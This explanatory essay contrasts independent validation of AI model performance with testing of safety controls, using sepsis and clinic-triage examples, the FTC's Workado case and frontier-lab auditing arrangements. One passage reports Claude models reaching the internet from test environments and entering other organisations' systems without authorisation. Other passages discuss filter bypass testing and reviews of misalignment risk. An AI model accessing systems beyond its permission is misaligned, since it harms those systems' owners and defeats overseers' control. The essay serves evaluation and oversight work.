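# Independent validation of AI model performance, and how it differs from testing safety controls

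## What it means to validate a model's performance

In independent validation, people who neither built nor sell an AI model gather evidence on whether it performs well enough for a stated use. Banks validate the models they use for lending, hospitals validate models that predict which patients will deteriorate, and anyone who buys an AI product has a similar task. A model can have good safety controls and still be poor at its task, so validating its performance is different from testing those controls, which are the filters, refusals and monitors that developers put around a model to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse.

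Validation often starts with a performance figure. Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its model for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is 95% accurate. To judge whether the model will work on its own wards, the hospital has to find out how the vendor defined accuracy, which patients the figure is based on, and who measured it.

A model's advertised accuracy can be far from its accuracy in actual use. Until June 2024 Workado, a company in Arizona, advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. According to *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint issued by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Two students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts,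 half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Their thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje, 2023), reported an accuracy of 98.2% on academic text. On other text their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Nobody has alleged that the students measured badly, but Workado used their result for academic text to advertise the detector for other kinds of writing. The FTC now bars the company from making such claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

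### Model, system and intended use

A model, in the narrow sense, is a mathematical construct that turns new input into a prediction or other output. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US medical regulator, the FDA, uses the term this way and reserves "device" for the whole product. The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, safety controls and human users. In the hospital, the model produces a risk score. The system also includes the threshold at which an alarm sounds, the screen that shows the score, and the nurse, who may be busy with another patient.

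Evidence about the model doesn't automatically apply to the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing warns that components that work well in one evaluation may perform differently when people and organisations interact with them in other ways.

The intended use is the task, users, population and setting for which someone offers the model, and all four matter. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a defibrillator that meets its requirements when professionals use it in an operating room, but not when a layperson uses the same device on a wet street at night.

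A model is fit for purpose if it performs well enough for its intended use, judged against a stated requirement. A model that misses one sepsis case in five may be fit for purpose as a second check behind an experienced nurse, but not as the only check. No statistic determines what level of performance is adequate, and Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call the choice of an inadequate level subjective. They also object to the phrase "a validated model". It sounds like approval for use, but may mean only that somebody ran a study and labelled it a validation.

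### Verification, validation and audit

In verification, engineers check that they built a system to its specification, while in validation, someone checks that the system does the job its users need done. IEEE's overview *System Verification And Validation* describes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the correct system. The Norwegian detector would probably have passed verification against a specification that read "tell ChatGPT's research abstracts from human ones", but it would have failed validation as a checker of marketing copy.

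NIST observes that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's specific requirements, along with some insight into the user. So a developer who doesn't know where a model will be used can verify it thoroughly but can't fully validate it. The buyer knows the setting but usually lacks the developer's technical insight.

People use these terms inconsistently, so vendor documents are likely to be confusing. Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training, so a "validation accuracy" in a technical report may well be the figure they used to pick the model. The FDA tells manufacturers to avoid that sense in their submissions. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines verification as confirming that a claim about past events or existing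 results is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. This differs from the engineers' distinction, but it is useful because it shows that validation is partly a forecast. As late as August 2026, NIST was still asking the public, with its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

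An audit may not involve validation. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an auditor can examine a product or a management system, and the word is used for both in AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the AI system's properties and capabilities. Only technology-oriented audits overlap with validation. A process auditor can find a vendor's records in order even if its model misses half the sepsis cases. Kim and colleagues assess both process and outcomes in their own framework because they assume that good process shapes how a system behaves, though they acknowledge that they have not tested that link causally. In banking, under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026),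 internal auditors generally review how a bank manages its models and leave validation to others.

### Who tests, and on whose data

The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies testers by their relation to the thing being tested. A first party provides it. A second party has a user's interest in it. Examples include the hospital that may buy the sepsis model, a consumer group, and a regulator that protects consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant from an outside firm who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

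Kim and colleagues are less strict than ISO/IEC. They call an assessment third-party when the assessors are external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include a colleague from another department. On the ISO/IEC reading, neither that colleague nor the hospital is a third party, although the hospital's own test is independent of the vendor.

The "external" in "external validation" describes the data, and anyone can do the testing. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as evaluating a model's predictions in a different but relevant dataset that played no part in development. The new data may come from the same place at a later time (temporal validation) or from another place (geographic validation). Sivesind and Winje carried out a kind of external validation when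 they ran their own academic detector on non-academic text. Conversely, an outside firm can rerun a vendor's model on the vendor's own test set. This would catch false reporting, but the hospital would learn little about how the model performs on its patients.

New data and new people guard against different failures. New data guard against overfitting, in which a model picks up accidents of the data used to build it. Collins and colleagues showed how large this effect can be, using a model that predicts death within 28 days of a traumatic injury. They gave it 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise, and rebuilt it on 500 samples at each of several sizes, scoring each version on the same data used to build it. With all 20,207 patients, the model scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the small samples, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A developer who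 happened to have one of the high-scoring samples could have published an excellent result without being dishonest.

An outside validator guards against someone with a stake in the result splitting a dataset at random again and again until the score is good. Collins and colleagues warn of this practice, and they call it a misnomer to describe the two halves of one dataset as "independent". The FTC also used the word loosely when it announced its case against Workado. It credited the damaging figures to "independent testing", but the testers, though independent of Workado, had made the model themselves.

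Even when independent evaluators test a model on external data, those data must match the model's intended use. Riley and colleagues mention UK Biobank, a large and convenient research collection whose participants were aged 40 to 69. A good result there doesn't show how well a model works for younger or older patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues more generally that one favourable external result cannot prove a model works everywhere. The hospital is asking only whether the model works on its own wards, which is easier to answer.

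### The measures

Suppose the hospital runs the sepsis model on data from 2,000 past patients. It compares the model's flags with a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the right answer. Here, that might be the diagnosis agreed on by specialists who read the full records. The counts below are invented.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80 | 80 | 160 |
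| Model does not flag | 20 | 1,820 | 1,840 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

**Accuracy** is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. Here it is 1,900 of 2,000, or 95%, as the vendor claimed. But when cases are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are. A model that never flagged anyone would also be right about 1,900 of these patients, or 95%.

**Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 1,820 of 1,900, or about 96%. The model that never flags anyone has a sensitivity of zero, which makes its failure easy to see.

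**Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who are cases. Here it is 80 of 160, or 50%, so half the alarms a nurse responds to are false. It also depends on how common sepsis is. On a ward where 1% of patients have it instead of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 16%, or roughly five false alarms for each real one, even though accuracy would rise slightly to nearly 96%.

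Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". People confuse these measures even in legal cases. In the same announcement, the FTC gave Workado's "accuracy rate" on general text as 53%, but in its complaint that figure is the share of AI-written text the model detected, which is sensitivity. Accuracy was as high as 74.5%. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human texts, so nearly all its mistakes were failures to detect AI text. A teacher worried about false accusations would find such a detector less alarming than the 53% suggests, while a marketer checking whether AI copy will pass as human would find it close to useless.

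Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a threshold. Most models of this kind produce a score, and the hospital decides how high it must be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, and the **area under the ROC curve** (AUROC, or c statistic) summarizes it in one number. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Collins and colleagues used this measure to score their injury model.

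AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted probability would not change it. **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which AUROC does not measure. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the condition.

A model can rank patients by risk well but estimate their actual risks badly. Riley and colleagues applied a model for predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients, to 38,642 others from the same dataset. The AUROC was a respectable 0.81. Predicted risks up to 15% matched the observed deaths well, but above 20% the model overestimated the risk. A doctor could have used it to decide whom to see first, but it would have been a mistake to quote its higher percentages to a patient's family.

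All these figures are estimates from a sample, and a **confidence interval** gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the test were repeated on 100 samples, about 95 of the standard 95% intervals would contain the true value. The hospital's 80% sensitivity is calculated only from its 100 sepsis patients, however large the full sample, and its interval is about 71% to 87%. If there had been only 20 sepsis patients and the model had caught 16, the sensitivity would still be 80%, but the interval would be about 58% to 92%. The heart-attack model's AUROC had an interval of 0.80 to 0.82. For a breast cancer model that Riley and colleagues tested on 686 patients, the AUROC at five years was 0.71, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.76. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so a model tested on the wrong patients can still have a narrow interval around an irrelevant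 figure.

### Where the practice came from

IEEE traces the vocabulary of verification and validation to software engineering, reliability engineering and formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check programs). In independent verification and validation, a team separate from the developers checks the software. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI, describes an approach descended from this tradition, in which practitioners try to guarantee a minimum or average level of performance under various conditions, often in fields such as autonomous driving. Such guarantees require a deep understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for many general-purpose models. The survey found this approach to be one of the least common in recent AI venues.

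Most of the statistics came from medicine, where researchers had long been building models to estimate a patient's risk and had produced far more than were used. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* counts more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, very few of them in routine use. An earlier review, *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, called the unused models a considerable waste of research. Researchers responded in part with a reporting guideline, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, known as TRIPOD. Its developers held that every study presenting a new model should at least estimate how much the model's performance is overstated when measured on the data used to build it.

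In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance to banks on model risk, meaning the losses that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. It replaced that guidance in April 2026. Bank validators compare a model's outputs with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis. Supervisors also look for "effective challenge", their term for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. Clinical researchers had defined external validation by where the data came from, but bank supervisors cared at least as much about who reviewed the model and whether they had the authority to get it changed.

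## How performance validation differs from testing safety controls

Banks and clinical researchers developed their validation methods mainly for models that output a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or a patient will die. Many organisations now buy assistants that run on general-purpose language models. These models can produce text on almost any subject, including how to do serious harm, so developers add safety controls and test those too. A buyer who asks a vendor for evidence may get a lot of test results, most of them about the safety controls.

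In an invented example, a group of clinics receives more messages through its website than its nurses can read promptly. A vendor offers an assistant that sorts the messages into urgent ones, which nurses would read within an hour, and non-urgent ones, which would wait until the next working day. The assistant runs on a language model from a large AI company, which has put a filter in front of the model to block requests for help with poisons, weapons or self-harm.

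The clinics want to know how many urgent messages the assistant will catch and how many routine ones it will wrongly send to the nurses. The AI company wants to know whether someone determined to misuse the model can get past the filter. Both might describe this as checking that the assistant is safe, so people can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. Developers also test for dangerous capabilities by finding out the most a model can do in a field such as weapons development or hacking.

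| | Performance validation | Testing safety controls | Dangerous-capability testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system does its intended job well enough | The controls prevent harm and misuse, even under attack | The model's dangerous abilities stay below a stated level |
| Inputs | Ordinary cases, in their usual mix | Deliberate attempts to cause failure | Hard tasks from the dangerous field |
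| Right answer | A reference standard | A policy on what the system must block or refuse | A working solution to the task |
| Statistic | Average rates, such as sensitivity, with confidence intervals | Breaches found, their severity and the effort they took | The best result the testers could obtain |
| Expertise | The job, its users and statistics | Simulated attacks and the harmful subject | Getting the most out of a model, and the dangerous subject |
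| What a pass permits | Use for the stated job in the stated setting | Access for people who might misuse the model | Release without extra controls against that danger |

### Ordinary messages and deliberate attacks

To measure the assistant's performance, a validator would collect past messages with the clinics' usual mix of rashes, repeat prescriptions and occasional emergencies. That sample would be nearly useless for testing the filter, because hardly any of the messages would be attacks. Safety testers have to write their own inputs and pick the ones most likely to cause a failure. In a report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, draws the same distinction between evaluations of normal operation and adversarial testing, which looks for weaknesses under deliberate attack.

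The right answers also come from different sources. For the clinics, the right answer is what experienced nurses agree should have happened to a message, though they won't always agree. For the filter, it is set by a policy that states what the system must block. The AI company writes that policy, so testers can find that the filter enforces it perfectly even though the policy forbids the wrong things. For example, a rule against any discussion of overdoses might suit a homework helper but would be bad for a clinic.

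A validator reports rates measured on a sample of the clinics' real messages, so they also forecast next month's rates if the traffic stays much the same. Safety testers can report a rate too, say six successes in 200 attempts, but it is hard to know what that rate refers to. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams may miss new ways to get past the controls. A better team might have succeeded 60 times. It is usually more informative for testers to report what they got the system to do, how serious it was and how long it took them.

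Validating the assistant requires people who know triage and people who know statistics. For adversarial testing, the Frontier Model Forum recommends experience in red teaming (simulating attacks) and knowledge of the harmful subject, such as chemistry. An excellent red team could test the filter without noticing that the assistant mistakes sepsis for flu, because checking the assistant's medical accuracy isn't part of its task.

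If the assistant passes its validation, the clinics have grounds for using it on their own patients' messages, though a children's hospital would need its own evidence. Passing the filter's tests gives the AI company grounds for letting strangers use the model. That decision covers all its customers at once and every purpose they may have, so the test results are of very little use in judging how well the model serves any one of them.

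### The most a model can do

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators try to find the upper limit of what a model can do. They may ask for a version with little safety training, because refusals would hide some of its abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its member companies use the result to decide whether a model needs safety controls. They first assess whether the model crosses a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds controls, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

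A test meant to find the upper limit of a model's abilities can fail because it has too few hard tasks, a problem with no parallel in validation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. These results would please a company choosing a coding assistant, but METR needed more hard tasks to set an upper bound. It relied partly on other evidence, including past trends, to conclude that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

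The evaluators also saw the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. Such lapses matter less when the aim is to find the most a model can do. A buyer would want to know how often they happen in everyday work, and 38 tasks picked for their difficulty can't show that.

Developers often call safety controls "mitigations". Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should test models both before and after adding them. Pre-mitigation tests measure what an attacker could obtain if the controls failed or if someone stole the model. Post-mitigation tests measure whether the controls work, but they don't show how much harm a failure would do. A model may also look safe in pre-mitigation tests merely because it isn't very capable, and that result alone is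 no evidence that the same safeguards would be good enough for its successor.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that newer ones have long since replaced. They had no access to versions without safety controls, so they used chemistry questions related to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough not to set off the filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, while each of the others complied with fewer than 15%. Only this second test showed a clear difference between o1 and GPT-4o. The researchers set cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they describe as arbitrary, so the results demonstrate the method and are not a safety rating.

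GPT-4o also did well on one kind of test and badly on another. Its high knowledge score would count in its favour for someone choosing a chemistry tutor, but would be a warning to someone testing for dangerous capabilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the reverse pattern, refusing most dangerous requests, but on this evidence it would have been the weakest tutor of the four.

The clinics need to know how well the assistant does ordinary work with the safety controls on. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies report both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation tests, but neither test measures this. The pre-mitigation test measures dangerous knowledge with the controls off, and the post-mitigation test measures refusals with them on.

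### Averages and worst cases

Suppose that safety testers make 300 attempts to get past the filter and every one fails. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. A success rate above 1% would make such a clean run even less likely. The testers can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of attempts like theirs. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean attempts.)

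A 1% failure rate would be excellent for the clinics but is less reassuring for a filter, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The true rate may be far below the 1% upper bound, but 300 clean attempts can't show that it is. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, and testers would need nearly 6,000 clean attempts to demonstrate it. To meet the same 5% limit over 10,000 attempts, which is not many for a public website, they would need more than half a million.

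Even these calculations overstate how well the filter works, because they treat the attempts as independent and the odds of success as fixed. If the testers tried 300 variations on one idea, they have mostly learned that this idea doesn't work. Attackers learn from their failures and from each other, so their hundredth attempt is likely to be better than their first. Once one of them finds an approach that works, others can repeat it, and the average success rate of earlier attempts no longer matters much. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many different people are trying.

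Next month's messages from patients will mostly resemble last month's, and a missed message doesn't teach the next patient how to get past the assistant. The harm from missed messages also adds up case by case, so it is sensible to describe it with an average. If the clinics receive 1,000 urgent messages a year and the assistant misses 3%, they should expect about 30 misses and can prepare for them, for example by telling patients to phone if nobody has replied within an hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss in the first 100 urgent messages is about 95%, so a clinic that couldn't tolerate a single miss should not rely on the assistant alone. With a filter against weapons advice, a single request that gets through may cause most of the harm, since the person who gets the information can copy it and pass it on.

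The same difference affects how much evidence one result provides. One missed message barely helps a validator decide whether the assistant's sensitivity is 97% or 90%. But one successful attack proves that the filter can fail, which hundreds of unsuccessful attacks can't rule out.

### Performance with the controls on

The clinics can't treat the filter as somebody else's business, because it affects the assistant's performance. Suppose that the model, tested without the filter, flags 97% of urgent messages. The AI company designed the filter for the general public, and some urgent messages resemble the requests it is meant to stop. A patient who has swallowed too many tablets may ask how many are fatal. Suppose that the filter wrongly blocks 4% of urgent messages, and that a blocked message never reaches the model and so ends up in the slow queue. Out of 1,000 urgent messages, this would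 happen:

| | Urgent messages |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks the message | 40 |
| The message reaches the model, which flags it | 931 |
| The message reaches the model, which misses it | 29 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The system catches 0.96 × 0.97, or about 93%. This drop from 97% to 93% more than doubles the number of missed patients, from 30 to 69. The blocked messages may also be among the most serious, since they mention overdoses and self-harm.

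Multiplying the two rates assumes that the filter is equally likely to block messages the model would have caught and messages it would have missed. If the model would have caught all 40 blocked messages, the system would catch 930. If the model would have missed 30 of them, the system would catch 960. The true rate could be anywhere from 93% to 96%, and the clinics can find out only by running real messages through the whole system. A published figure for how often the filter blocks harmless requests from the public wouldn't help much, because few of those requests come from people describing an emergency.

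Safety testers could easily miss this problem, because a stricter filter will always look better if they count only the attacks it stops. Suppose the AI company responds to a successful attack by tightening the filter, which then blocks 8% of urgent messages. The attack results improve, but the assistant's sensitivity falls to about 89%, and the clinics may not know that anything has changed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give this kind of change as a reason to distrust old test results. A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, filters and tools, and they warn that replacing one safety filter with another can materially change the likelihood of harmful failures, even if the model stays the same.

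Sometimes there is a simple fix. If the vendor sent every blocked message to a nurse, about 971 of the 1,000 urgent messages would get a nurse's attention within the hour, slightly more than the model alone would flag. The nurses would also have to read whatever else the filter blocks, including any real attacks. Retraining the model would be the wrong fix because the loss comes from the filter. The clinics would know this only if someone had also tested the model by itself, so that test is still worth running, but the test with the controls on is the one that measures what patients will experience.

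An assistant that labelled every message "not urgent" could pass any test of its resistance to misuse, because it would never give anyone dangerous information, but its sensitivity to urgent messages would be zero. Workado's detector, a real product, had a similar weakness. It missed a lot of AI-written text, and no filter or refusal training would have fixed that.

### When an inaccurate model is unsafe

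A doctor might object that this distinction makes little sense in medicine, because if the assistant leaves a heart attack patient in the slow queue, it endangers the patient whether the fault lies in the model's accuracy or in its controls. This view has some support among people who work on AI safety. Brundage and colleagues list false medical information among the harmful failures that developers already need to prevent, and the audits they propose would cover harm from a system with "an unreliable performance profile".

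An inaccurate medical assistant can cause harm, as the objection says, so it shouldn't be called safe just because its filter withstood a red team. But neither test can replace the other. Attacks on the filter won't show how often the assistant misses a heart attack, because the testers never send it a representative sample of ordinary messages. The harm from inaccuracy is therefore another reason to validate the model's performance separately.

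The objection should also affect how the clinics judge performance. An assistant with a sensitivity of 97% could handle common emergencies well but miss half the strokes. The validator should therefore assess the most dangerous conditions separately and not let a low number of false alarms make up for missed emergencies. Good medical validation thus uses some worst-case reasoning.

Ordinary use can also resemble an attack. Once patients learn that a machine decides who gets a reply within the hour, some will exaggerate their symptoms. They mean no harm, but they are adapting to the system much as an attacker would. If patients had no reason to exaggerate when they wrote the clinics' past messages, a validator who tests only on those messages would miss this behaviour.

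### What frontier arrangements cover

Most of the current effort to get outsiders to examine the most capable models, often called frontier models, concerns dangerous capabilities and safety controls. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new term for AI. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place the White House now lists SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document runs to two pages and sets out four layers of oversight:

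- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

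The companies also committed to ensuring that their models do not hack into technical systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. A performance score could easily miss such behaviour, because a model can complete its task and still access systems it shouldn't in the process.

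The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", as the White House put it in remarks reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

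None of the four layers concerns how accurately a model does the job a customer uses it for. If the company behind the clinics' assistant has signed the accord, its auditor could do everything the accord calls for without looking at any patient messages. The Frontier Model Forum says its report on third-party assessment does not cover "general model performance evaluations".

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes broader audits, in which independent experts with access to confidential information would verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Unreliable performance falls under unintended behaviour, but only when the consequences are serious enough. When Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents,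 they left out those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. Under that rule, the audit would exclude an assistant that only wasted nurses' time with false alarms, and it is unclear whether it would cover one that occasionally missed an emergency.

Their audits would also examine the developer of the underlying model, but not companies that build products on it without significantly extending its capabilities. The clinics' vendor is probably such a company. Brundage and colleagues recognise this gap and call for separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings. They also found that, as of December 2025, outside assessors concentrated on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and comparatively rarely examined developers' safety controls.

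A review from October 2026 shows how much can depend on the capability evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. It claims separately that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment were present. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it requested no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

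Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less to their judgement, and they thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Bowen and colleagues had warned about this situation, in which a model seems safe largely because of what it can't yet do. Agreement on those grounds is still useful, but the risk has to be reassessed for each more capable model, and the agreement is weak evidence that the controls would work if needed.

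By then, the evidence on a related capability, automating AI research, was already less reassuring. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for that capability.

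## Who can validate a model, and what makes them independent

The clinics in the invented example still need somebody to find out how many urgent messages their assistant misses. That is outside the role of the auditors that AI companies will hire under the White House accord. The clinics could use their own staff or turn to a consultancy, a laboratory, a university or an insurer. These candidates differ in what they can find out and in what they stand to gain from the answer.

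### The candidates

| Candidate | Third party? | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team inside the user's organisation | No | Knows the work and has the data | Sees little of the vendor's technical information |
| Consultancy | Depends on who directs its work | Can supply statisticians quickly | Wants the client to hire it again |
| Accredited laboratory or certifier | Usually | Tests consistently against a published standard | Often has no standard for the particular task |
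| EU notified body | Yes | Can refuse a certificate that the provider needs | Checks legal requirements, not one buyer's needs |
| University | Yes, unless it built or uses the model | Has specialists who can usually publish | Often slow, and may be developing a rival model |
| Regulator | In ordinary speech, yes | Can demand evidence | Rarely has the staff to test for one buyer |
| Insurer | Yes | Loses money if it is too optimistic | Looks at its own costs, not all the harm |

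A team inside the clinics can get past messages, ask nurses what should have happened to each one, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the assistant. All of this would be slower and more expensive for an outsider. But the team may report to the manager who chose the assistant. Bank supervisors deal with this problem by asking whether internal reviewers have enough standing to force changes.

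Hiring a consultancy doesn't automatically produce a third-party validation. A consultant does first-party work if the vendor controls it, and second-party work if it takes instructions from the clinics. Second-party work may suit the clinics, since they want to know the truth about the assistant. They will find it harder to judge whether the consultancy is any good. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government's technology department, DSIT, counted some 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but called the quality of their services unclear.

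The ISO/IEC vocabulary counts some regulators as second parties, although most people would call a regulator a third party. The label matters less to the clinics than a regulator's power to demand evidence that a vendor would refuse to show a customer.

An insurer gets involved when a vendor guarantees a level of performance. Suppose the vendor promises to refund the clinics' $100,000 annual fee if the assistant catches fewer than 90% of urgent messages. If an insurer puts the chance of a refund at 5%, the expected cost of covering the promise is $5,000, and it will charge more than that to allow for expenses and uncertainty. The insurer needs validation evidence to estimate that chance, and it will lose money if the evidence overstates the assistant's performance. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. Insurers more generally now consider assurance practices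 when deciding on coverage, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, an article from the British technology trade association techUK.

The premium reflects only the refund, though, and the harm to a patient from a missed stroke could far exceed the clinics' fee. Once the policy is in force, the insurer also gains if sensitivity is measured above 90%, so somebody else should measure it. The clinics can still learn from the price. If an insurer wants $40,000 to cover a $100,000 refund, it either doubts the vendor's figures or has too little data to judge them.

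### What accreditation covers

In accreditation, a national body checks that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to do a particular kind of assessment. In the UK that body is UKAS. The main standards cover different kinds of work:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories that test or calibrate things. Such a laboratory could run the assistant on 2,000 messages and report what share of the urgent ones it flagged.
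- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, which examine an item or an installation and often rely on professional judgement. An inspector could look at how the clinics had set up the assistant, including where blocked messages go.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes or services. A certifier could confirm that the assistant meets a published standard for triage software, provided that a suitable one exists.

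Accreditation covers only the activities in an organisation's stated scope, so a laboratory's accreditation for testing medical electronics doesn't show that it can evaluate language models. Even a competent evaluator can properly apply a method that can't support the intended claim, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out.

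UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. That certificate covers a vendor's processes, not how well its assistant works. The British Standards Institution offers a service closer to what the clinics need. According to DSIT, its staff assess a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended.

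### When EU law requires an outside body

The EU's AI Act requires an outside assessment for only some of the systems it classes as high-risk. The assessor is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products against EU law. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the assessment routes open to a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, so the dates below come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

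| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

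Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a provider that assesses itself must verify its quality management system and examine its technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines both, and can ask for further tests or run its own if the provider's are inadequate. Self-assessment means that from December 2027 the company that sells a hiring tool may be the only one to have checked it against the Act before it goes on sale. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to such uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

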